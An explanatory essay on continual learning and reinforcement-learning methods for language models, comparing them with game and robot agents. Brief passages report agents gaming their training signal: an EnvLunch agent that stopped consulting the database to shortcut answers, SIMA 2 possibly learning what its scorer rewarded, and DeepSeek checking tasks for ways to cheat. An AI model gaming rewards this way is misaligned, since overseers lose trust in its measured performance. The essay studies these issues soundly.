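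Programming is also an unusually favourable example, because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to know. Patel asked Amodei about video editors, who spend months learning what an audience likes. Amodei replied that an AI could look through past interviews, earlier edits and viewers' comments, and ask the staff questions. This might work, but it assumes that people can explain their taste or that the AI can infer it from that material.

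### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel replied in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argued that reinforcement learning works well only if a task has a checkable result and is also "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. In programming, a developer can give each copy an identical version of a project with a feature missing. But a thousand agents can't practise buying things on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

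Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for models to practice on, but this takes a lot of work. He expects rapid progress once models can write accurate imitations themselves.

Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months. This fast progress doesn't contradict Patel's explanation, because OSWorld runs on virtual computers that a tester can reset. Patel also mentions other possible causes of slow progress. Pretraining includes much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video uses about a million tokens of context. Computer use is therefore consistent with his explanation but doesn't separate it from these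 other causes.

The problem is much worse for elections, lawsuits and new companies. GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point, but no candidate can run the same campaign twice. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 5.3 million attempts. The United States holds 33 or 34 regular Senate elections every two years, so an AI that took part in all of them would need more than 300,000 years to make that many attempts. Voters and opponents would also change over that time.

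This rules out training directly on elections, but a model might still be able to win one. Human politicians rely on general skills rather than rehearsing thousands of campaigns. Amodei and Patel disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model such skills. Patel calls it an open question. Amodei was also less certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

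Patel's doubts rest partly on Amodei's remark that a model may perform worse on texts longer than those it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. METR's time horizons have since reached 27 hours, which suggests either that skills do extend to longer tasks or that companies now train on longer ones, but outsiders can't tell which.

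Patel also argues that the most useful information appears only when people use a model. This includes how an organisation works, what its staff want and which mistakes the model tends to make. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for users, and says this does almost nothing to improve the models.

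That is probably an exaggeration, since companies can train later models on conversations from users who allow it. In December 2025, Patel himself said he expected diminishing returns from this kind of learning. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, but doubted that the millionth would see anything important the others had missed.

### Thirty-five million to one

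Patel also uses his storage figures for Llama 3 70B to argue that lessons have to go into the weights. The context figure, 320 kilobytes per token, is the size of what engineers call the KV cache, where the model keeps numbers for each token it has read. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so the calculation is:

Context: 320 × 1,024 × 8 ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

Weights: 70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

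Ratio: 2.6 million / 0.075 ≈ 35 million

Patel calls this a difference in how much information the model stores per token. He thinks models learn so quickly from what they read in their context because they store so much information about each token there. But that memory grows with every token, so he concludes that it can't hold everything a model learns from more and more users.

The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in information. The model calculates those 320 kilobytes from the text and its own weights, so they contain no information about the text that wasn't already in it. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one. Dividing 17 by 0.075 gives a ratio of about 230. With the 3 bits per token that Ord estimates for most of pretraining, the ratio is 40.

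The figure for the weights is also an average over everything the model read. If Meta had trained on twice as much text, the average would have halved, even if the model had learned as much from each important page. Trained only on a million tokens of a company's records, the same weights would have room for about 1.1 million bits per token. So the weights have plenty of room for the details of one job. The training is difficult because it takes many examples and can damage what the model already knows, and the storage ratio is not evidence of either problem.

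The 320-kilobyte figure is better evidence about cost. In the February interview, Patel suggested that six months of experience might take 10 to 100 million tokens. If Llama 3 70B could handle contexts that long, it would need this much memory for each user:

| Length of context | Context memory | The same text in a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 330 gigabytes | about 4 megabytes |
| 10 million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | about 40 megabytes |
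| 100 million tokens | 33 terabytes | about 400 megabytes |

The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and even the shortest of these contexts would need more than twice that much memory. But a company could keep the text in a file and load only the relevant parts. It could also compress the cache or use a design that looks up only part of it. Patel mentions both options and doesn't think the model's architecture is the main obstacle.

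Another reason he gives for compressing experience is that forgetting details can help people see general patterns. Some people with an exceptional memory for random numbers or nonsense syllables have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. This is an argument for keeping less detail, but a short written lesson would also do that.

Giving each user a personal set of weights would also waste computing power. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 conversations share the same weights. A single person with a separate version might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently. A large company could generate enough traffic to avoid this inefficiency.

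A cheaper option is to share the main weights and train a small LoRA add-on for each user or task. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, each add-on takes about as much memory as a short phone video, and LoRA works for small adjustments but not for large new skills.

### A world too big for any fixed model

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed think the idea of finishing a model before its release is wrong. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their new company, Oak Lab, they base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Even the two largest AI systems couldn't fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

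Javed gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Javed wants AI systems to be able to adapt in the same way when something that has always been true for them stops being true.

The world is almost certainly too complex for any model to learn completely, but a model needs continual learning only if changing its context isn't enough to adapt it. Javed accepts that a model already changes its predictions when its context changes. Learning to walk again is a convincing example of the need for continual learning, because it involves rebuilding a skill over several years. But a note in the context is enough to tell a model about a new colleague or a changed price.

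金 (2026) reports in *强化学习之父* that Sutton went further in a July 2026 speech, saying that training on fixed collections of human data had reached its limit. OpenAI measured its pretraining loss falling about seven times as fast since February, which suggests otherwise. However, some of the new training data may have been machine-generated, so the measurements don't show how much useful human text is left.

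The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a model already knew. Sutton calls this "totally curable", with a method that has two parts. The first is to give each weight its own step size, which controls how far training can move it:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A weight's gradient shows which way to change it, and how strongly, to reduce the current error. Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 1, but the first has a step size of 0.1 and the second has a step size of 0.0001. The first moves by 0.1, while the second moves a thousand times less and stays close to the value that earlier training gave it. The system would learn the step sizes as well as the weights, and most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a small part of the network.

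The second part is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating gradients. A network starts with random weights, and Sutton argues that ordinary training gradually uses up the variety this provides. Continual backpropagation restores it in the following way:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Keep a score for each unit (one of the small elements that make up the network), based on how active it is and how much it influences the next layer.
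3. From time to time, remove a few of the lowest-scoring units, sparing any that are too new to judge.
4. Replace them with new units that have random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so they don't disturb the network until training finds a use for them.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the method, continual backpropagation, in Nature in 2024. In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept their ability to learn new pairs.

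That is good evidence against loss of plasticity, a different problem in which a network gets worse at learning new things. The experiment didn't test whether the networks remembered the old pairs, so it doesn't support the claim about forgetting. Sutton attributes protection against forgetting mainly to the step sizes, but neither he nor Javed reported results for these on a large language model.

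Javed also said that developers couldn't add the method to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because the system has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He expects such models to be worse than existing ones at first, and he thinks the large companies are too committed to their products to accept that.

### Hundreds of small updates

Developers who already update models for particular customers describe the problem more practically. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* reports what they said about continual learning.

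According to O'Neill, when a developer keeps making small updates to a model for one company or task, the model starts to lose general abilities after several hundred updates. This happens both with supervised fine-tuning and with on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's predictions on the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of the model's existing knowledge, but for the same reason it can't add much new knowledge.

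This is a problem for Patel's June proposal to use self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation, to move what a model learns in a session into its weights. He expected this to leave unrelated knowledge mostly intact. Adhinarta and colleagues' results with SDPO are also discouraging, since training a model on one science usually made it worse at other subjects. Their models learned from feedback on exam-style questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect that learning from a week of real work would do less damage.

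Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a more encouraging experiment at Thinking Machines. Training an assistant on new internal knowledge damaged its earlier behaviour, and on-policy distillation then restored that behaviour. This could be consistent with O'Neill's experience, because distillation might repair the damage from one round of training but not stop damage from building up over hundreds of rounds.

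Millidge saw a basic conflict between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones. He said the gains from continuing to train the same base model eventually level off, which is why companies train a new one. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that if superintelligence has not transformed the world by 2036, the most likely technical reason is that continual learning remains unsolved and models generalise poorly. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice.

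Other researchers are trying new architectures. Google's Nested Learning uses some layers that change quickly to absorb new information and others that change slowly to protect old knowledge. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard designs on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

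In the same article, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. O'Neill's account suggests that it was still unsolved in September, at least outside the most secretive laboratories. Patel had expected slower progress. In December 2025 he predicted that a company would soon release something it called continual learning, but he thought matching people at it could take another five to ten years.

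### Frequent releases and what products do now

In June 2025, Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that regular improvements from frequent releases would feel like continual learning to most users. He said long reinforcement learning runs make such releases easy, because a company can copy the model partway through a run, give the copy some final training in safety and style, and release it while the main run continues. He thought a model that truly learned from its own experience would require a scientific breakthrough that nobody could predict.

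Two months later, he replied to Patel in Interconnects that the rest of the problem was mainly giving models enough context. Everything he had published there came to about 500,000 tokens, by GPT-5 Pro's estimate, and would already fit into some models' contexts. He expected better memory and search to make models seem to adapt rapidly by 2027. He admitted that he had never tried giving a model all of his writing.

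The September panel similarly expected the interval between new versions to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, and said that continual learning would then be solved. Hourly releases would keep a model up to date with the world, but if everyone received the same version, it still wouldn't learn how one laboratory prepares its slides.

Most products today use fixed weights and a store of notes. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is usually looking up text saved from earlier conversations. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, some companies, including Google for its Gemini models, also offer customers LoRA training, and the start-up Engram wants to train models on each customer's material instead of relying on huge prompts.

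Cursor has come closest to learning during use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Cursor uses reinforcement learning to make accepted suggestions more likely, and updates the model about every two hours, according to a Latent Space interview with Cursor's Ashvin Nair. O'Neill described a similar cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in which Cursor tests a new version every five hours and releases it only if it does better than the old one.

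This counts as continual learning because using the product makes lasting changes to the weights. It works partly because there is so much feedback. Patel puts Tab's traffic at more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million for each two-hour update. A programmer who received 500 suggestions a day would need about 180 years to provide that much feedback. Cursor can therefore use this method to teach the model what programmers in general accept, but not one person's habits. Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

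Cursor's method also involves no reflection. The model gets a score for each suggestion, as in other training from outcome rewards, but the scores come from real users. A model can therefore learn after release without learning by reflection, and vice versa.

Even if personal learning worked, Lambert wouldn't want the large companies to offer it. He compares it to TikTok's recommendations, which quickly learn what keeps each viewer watching, and he worries about giving a much more capable system the same kind of personal feedback. He would rather have models that remember past conversations, or small ones that learn on the user's own device.

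Safety testing would also become harder, because tests before release are less informative if the weights change afterwards. Patel points out that users might deliberately teach a shared model something harmful, and suggests that governments inspect models monthly or quarterly instead of only before release. He also expects strong commercial pressure to develop continual learning. Customers can now switch easily between companies' models, but replacing a model that had spent months learning about the business would be like firing an experienced employee.

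## Which improvements are open to language models but not to game-playing or robot systems?

Most improvements proposed for language models already have counterparts in games or robotics, and many of those work without language. Language lets researchers use these improvements on tasks whose goals nobody can express as coordinates or a score. A few things seem new. People can read and edit a model's lessons, models can pass lessons to each other as text, and a model can use what it learned in pretraining to explain a failure. Nobody has yet shown that any of these raises the level at which progress stops.

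Karpathy expected S-curves specific to language models because the Atari programs had neither language nor in-context learning. DQN, one of those programs, took in the last four frames of a game and output a value for each joystick move. If it kept losing lives on spikes, an engineer couldn't tell it that spikes are dangerous, because it had no input for a sentence. But language and in-context learning are separate abilities, and researchers have since built game agents with only one of them.

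### Learning from failed attempts

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but a language model can still find something useful in them by reviewing them in writing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for robots to learn from failures without words. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method therefore stores each attempt with the goal the program was given and again with a goal it reached, and trains on both.

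They tested this on a puzzle in which a program flips bits, one at a time, to turn one row of zeros and ones into another. The reward at each step is

r = 0 if the row matches the goal, and −1 otherwise

With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained program almost never reaches the goal, and every attempt gets the same score. Hindsight replay changes the goal to the row the attempt ended on, so the attempt counts as a success. DQN solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with hindsight replay. A simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects using this method.

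Relabelling is easy here because each goal is a row of bits or a position in space. The program can take the object's final position as a new goal, which the attempt is certain to have met. Relabelling is harder when the goal is a written request. In an example from *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, searches seven suppliers and finds one just above it. The agent's comparison was sound, and the attempt would have succeeded if the request had allowed a slightly higher price. But relabelling the attempt requires working out what the agent achieved and writing a request that fits.

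Ding used language models to relabel 3,000 failed attempts by GPT-3.5-turbo at tasks on the WebArena websites. One model wrote new requests for these attempts and another checked them, at a total cost of $2.98. Training on the relabelled failures as well as the successes raised success on new WebArena tasks by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone. The trained models were from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may have less to gain.

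Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since brought the method back to robotics, with language added, in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Suppose the instruction is to put a green container in a bowl, but the robot puts a roll of tape there. A second model watches the video and writes the instruction that the robot did carry out. It then scores the whole group of attempts against this new instruction, so GRPO has successes and failures to compare.

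With the new method, success on a real robot rose from 0 to 56 percent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 percent for ordinary GRPO. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, GRPO made no progress, while the new method reached 60 percent. The new method had relabelled some attempts as pulling the door open. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helped because the robot's model could reuse what it had learned about microwaves, doors and opening. If they are right, words help the model transfer practice from one task to another better than a list of coordinates would.

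Relabelling can also be used to write lessons. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), a model writes advice based on attempts and whether they succeeded. If an attempt is labelled as a failure, the model writes a warning about what went wrong, but if the same behaviour counts as a success under a different task, it writes instructions for that task. Relabelling improved success on all the benchmarks, and this version of it does require language.

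### Practising in an imagined world

EfficientZero, the program that beat the average human score on Atari after two hours of play, learns a model of a game and searches through possible moves inside that model before choosing one. Ye, Liu and colleagues built it on MuZero, a DeepMind program that works the same way (*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, 2021). MuZero's model learned from rewards, estimates of future rewards and the moves that its search rated highest. Ye and colleagues found that these signals provided too little information when the program could play for only two hours.

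EfficientZero learns from what happens on the screen as well as from the game's score. At each step, it predicts its own internal description of the next screen, then compares the prediction with its description of the screen that actually appears. Each comparison covers at least a few hundred numbers, whereas a reward is a single number. DQN, an earlier game-playing program, needed 500 times as much play to reach a similar level. EfficientZero's method gets around the problem Karpathy compared to sucking through a straw, that rewards carry little information, and it does so without using language.

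A series of programs called Dreamer takes the idea further. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. The program took up to 100 million steps, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes. When the researchers blocked each of its learning signals in turn, they found that it relied mostly on learning to predict what it would see, rather than on rewards.

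Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, then trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game at all:

1. The model watches recorded play and learns to predict the next frames. Only a small part of the video has to include the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. It learns to predict what players do in a given task and what reward follows.
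3. It practises with reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, which supply both the pictures and the rewards.

Dreamer 4 went on to collect diamonds in the actual game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Dwarkesh Patel proposes something similar for language models in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. After a work session, a user could give the command "/dream", and the model would write practice environments based on what it had seen at work and train in them, using a huge amount of computing power. Patel thinks this could become a "fourth axis of scaling", alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking, though he calls the idea speculative.

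Language models differ from Dreamer mainly in how they can build the imagined world. Dreamer needs a lot of footage of a game to learn how it behaves, while a language model that has read about online shops could write code that imitates one after seeing it in use. Developers could inspect the code, reset it and run a thousand copies at once, which would provide the repeatable practice that Patel thinks computer use lacks. But the model might leave something out. If it omitted the queue that delayed changes in the online shop where Hippo was tested, training in the imitation would teach the model not to wait for changes to take effect.

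### Models that make their own training tasks

DeepSeek already does part of what Patel describes. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's staff and outside partners use its latest model in their daily work and can send back records of that work, including failures. An automated pipeline builds imitations of the tools involved and recreates the conditions of a failure so the model can practise it repeatedly. For programming tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in a real project, another builds the environment, several attempt the task, and another looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to construct better tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness, but says this ability "remains far from perfect".

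DeepSeek left its training algorithms unchanged for this release. It attributes "essentially all" of the gains from post-training to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks and environments. That is its own assessment, but it is striking because DeepSeek invented the most common RLVR algorithm. DeepSeek's approach isn't quite what Patel proposes, since it combines material from many people to train one model for everyone, while he would have a model rehearse the work of a particular user.

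Other systems also turn failures into practice. *TRACE* (2026) includes a prompt that gives one model a description of a second model's mistake, the correct behaviour and the failed attempts. The first model must then code an environment that trains the missing skill with GRPO. Reflection has a different role here than in Karpathy's sketch, because the model's account of the failure determines what to practise, while the training uses an ordinary outcome reward. A wrong diagnosis would waste some training, but it wouldn't leave a false rule in the model's context.

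*Endless Terminals* (2026) generates command-line tasks for agents, along with tests that check whether the tasks were completed. It keeps only the tasks that an existing capable model can solve. This removes broken tasks, but it also removes any that are too hard for that model, which limits how difficult the remaining tasks can be.

Progress on self-made tasks is also easy to overestimate. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights trained on tasks from its own system's generator. On new tasks from the same generator, it succeeded in 55 of 188 attempts (29.3 percent), up from 40 (21.3 percent) for the previous version. A difference of 15 attempts could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the model may have improved only at the kind of task its generator produces, which is why the study distinguishes these tasks from ones that come from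 outside.

Self-made tasks may not need language to be useful, either. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) creates data-analysis tasks for agents without writing any task descriptions. A program runs a random series of valid operations on a database and shows the agent only the result. The agent then has to find operations that produce the same result. As in hindsight replay, whatever the actions produced becomes the goal.

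To stop the agent from simply printing the answer, the team also ran its solution on altered copies of the database, with 30 percent of the rows missing from most tables. Accuracy on held-back tasks of this kind rose from 28.1 to 46.1 with the copies. Without them, the agent stopped consulting the database, and its accuracy fell to 16.8.

After this warm-up, the agents went through ordinary reinforcement learning on real data-analysis tasks. They scored more than 9 percent higher on average than agents that had skipped the warm-up. The wordless tasks also helped more than tasks that the model wrote for itself about the same databases, and took 20 minutes to build, compared with more than four hours for the model's own tasks. The agents were still language models, and the method depends on having a list of valid operations that a program can combine at random, which exists for a database but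 not for an election campaign.

A system can also generate its own training environments without a language model. The 2026 survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* cites POET, a 2019 system that kept generating harder obstacle courses for simulated walkers. POET could vary only the features its designers had given it, such as gaps and stumps. A language model can write new kinds of environments in code, so its environments can differ in far more ways.

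### Learning within a session

Game agents can also learn in context, which Karpathy had listed among the things they lacked. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, achieved this at DeepMind without any language:

1. They trained many separate agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, each on its own task, and saved their entire histories, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones.
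2. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action in these histories.
3. They fixed its weights and gave it new tasks.

The second step minimises

L = −Σ log p(aₜ | h, oₜ)

where aₜ is the next action, oₜ is what the agent currently observes, and h is its history of observations, actions and rewards. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, with actions in place of words. Because the actions improve over the course of each history, the transformer can predict them well only by working out how an agent improves. The resulting agent got better at new tasks within its context, and it needed less experience than the algorithm that had produced its training data. A transformer trained only on expert play did poorly on a task of choosing between ten slot machines, presumably because expert play contains no examples of improvement.

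DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did something similar on a larger scale in 2023. After practising on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, it could work out an unfamiliar task within a few tries while its weights stayed fixed.

These agents learn from experience but can't use information given in words. In one of Laskin and colleagues' tests, an agent has to find an invisible goal in a room of 81 squares. A step onto an empty square rules out one of the 81, which provides log₂(81/80), or about 0.02 bits of information. A sentence naming the right square would provide log₂ 81, or 6.3 bits, and an agent that understood it wouldn't have to search.

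In-context learning in game-playing and robot systems is narrower than in language models and harder to produce. According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), collecting enough learning histories can require training thousands of agents, and the ability can fade as the transformer's training continues. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) is a recent attempt to scale up the method. Language models pick up in-context learning during pretraining, from text on almost every subject, so no one has to collect learning histories.

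### What text makes possible

If DQN kept walking into spikes, an engineer could change the reward or the training data and retrain it, but couldn't find the mistaken belief and correct it. An engineer can find and correct a mistake in a written lesson. When the IBM agent's rule for reading long lists turned out to be wrong, an engineer rewrote it without retraining the model. The closest older case is probably a program by Tsividis and colleagues that infers a game's rules in a symbolic form a person could read. But that form can describe only certain simple video games, a much narrower range than natural language covers.

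Text also moves easily between models. One game-playing network can take over what another has learned by copying its weights, if the two have the same design, or by training on the other's play. A language model can use a lesson written by another model without doing either, as long as it is capable of following the advice. Shalev and colleagues trained one model to write instructions for another whose weights never changed, and a prompt that GEPA developed with one company's model improved the performance of another company's model.

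General knowledge is harder to replace. Hindsight replay can record that the puck went to the right, but a program needs general knowledge to guess that the player hit it too late. A language model that reads "permission denied" after a failed command can guess the cause from that single failure because it has seen thousands of discussions of the message. Its guess may be wrong, as the experiments with lessons drawn from luck showed.

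*SIMA 2* (2025) suggests that a language model's general knowledge helps an agent play unfamiliar games, but is not enough without game training. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. Its predecessor also followed written instructions, but SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's language model. In Minecraft, which neither agent had played in training, the predecessor managed two of 50 types of task and SIMA 2 managed 26. The researchers credit Gemini's general knowledge for much of the improvement. But Gemini without game training succeeded at only 3.2 to 7.0 percent of tasks across ten games and simulated environments, depending on the version.

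### When robots and game agents run on language models

SIMA 2 also makes it harder to identify improvements that have "no analogue" in games. It taught itself ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never played. One Gemini model set tasks, another scored videos of SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it at first passed less than a quarter but eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced human players.

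SIMA 2 had trained against the same model that gave those scores, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what that model scored highly. In a more convincing separate test, people gave the trained agent instructions, and it got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The team also trained SIMA 2 in worlds that Genie 3, another Google model, generated from written descriptions. Training in generated cities improved its scores on most tasks in generated natural landscapes. This combines Dreamer's idea with tasks and worlds described in words, although most of the tasks only required finding the way to something.

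In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robotics will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulators. By Vedder's account, GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without special training because its pretraining included first-person video and recordings of remotely operated robots. Robot researchers still have no equivalent of the internet to supply most of their training data.

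Karpathy's distinction is therefore better drawn between systems with and without a pretrained language model than between chatbots and robots. A robot that can read could also use written lessons, but it would still have to learn to grip a cup by practising, and its attempts would cost far more than a language model's.

### What would count as a new S-curve

A method that reaches the old ceiling sooner is a better recipe. To start a new S-curve, a method would have to reach a higher ceiling than well-tuned reinforcement learning does with the same total compute. The levelling curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted shows why we can't judge a method's ceiling from its early results. The table gives invented pass rates for three methods that all start at 0.20. The second learns five times as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning but has the same ceiling, 0.61. The third learns four times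 more slowly but has a ceiling of 0.75.

| GPU-hours | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Faster, same ceiling | Slower, higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 50,000 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 500,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The method with the higher ceiling looks like a failure after 5,000 hours. Even after 50,000 hours, it is slightly behind the other method, which has almost stopped improving.

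A fair test of reflection against ordinary reinforcement learning would start both from the same base model and measure success on new tasks from outside the training system. It would count all the compute, including the compute used to write reflections, judge attempts and build environments, and it would run until both methods stopped improving. It would also include several good versions of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the highest performance it can reach depends on the training method.

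None of the methods here has passed such a test, though the robot experiments come closest. In simulation, Xu and colleagues' method reached GRPO's plateau in 6 training steps instead of about 30, and was still ahead after 40. That hints at a higher ceiling, but they compared the methods by the number of attempts, leaving out the compute used by the model with 235 billion weights that did the relabelling. That may be the right comparison for a real robot, whose time is often scarcer than computing power. The warm-up in Liu and colleagues' experiments helped most when the agents had few labelled examples to train on afterwards, which looks more like a head start than a higher ceiling.

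Environments that a model makes for itself are harder to classify, because Khatri and colleagues' curve describes one model on one set of problems. New problems can raise the curve's ceiling without a change in the training method, and DeepSeek's results may be an example. Patel's "dreaming" would count as a new axis of scaling if more compute spent on it kept improving a model's success at its user's real work, even after the same amount of extra training on existing environments had stopped helping.
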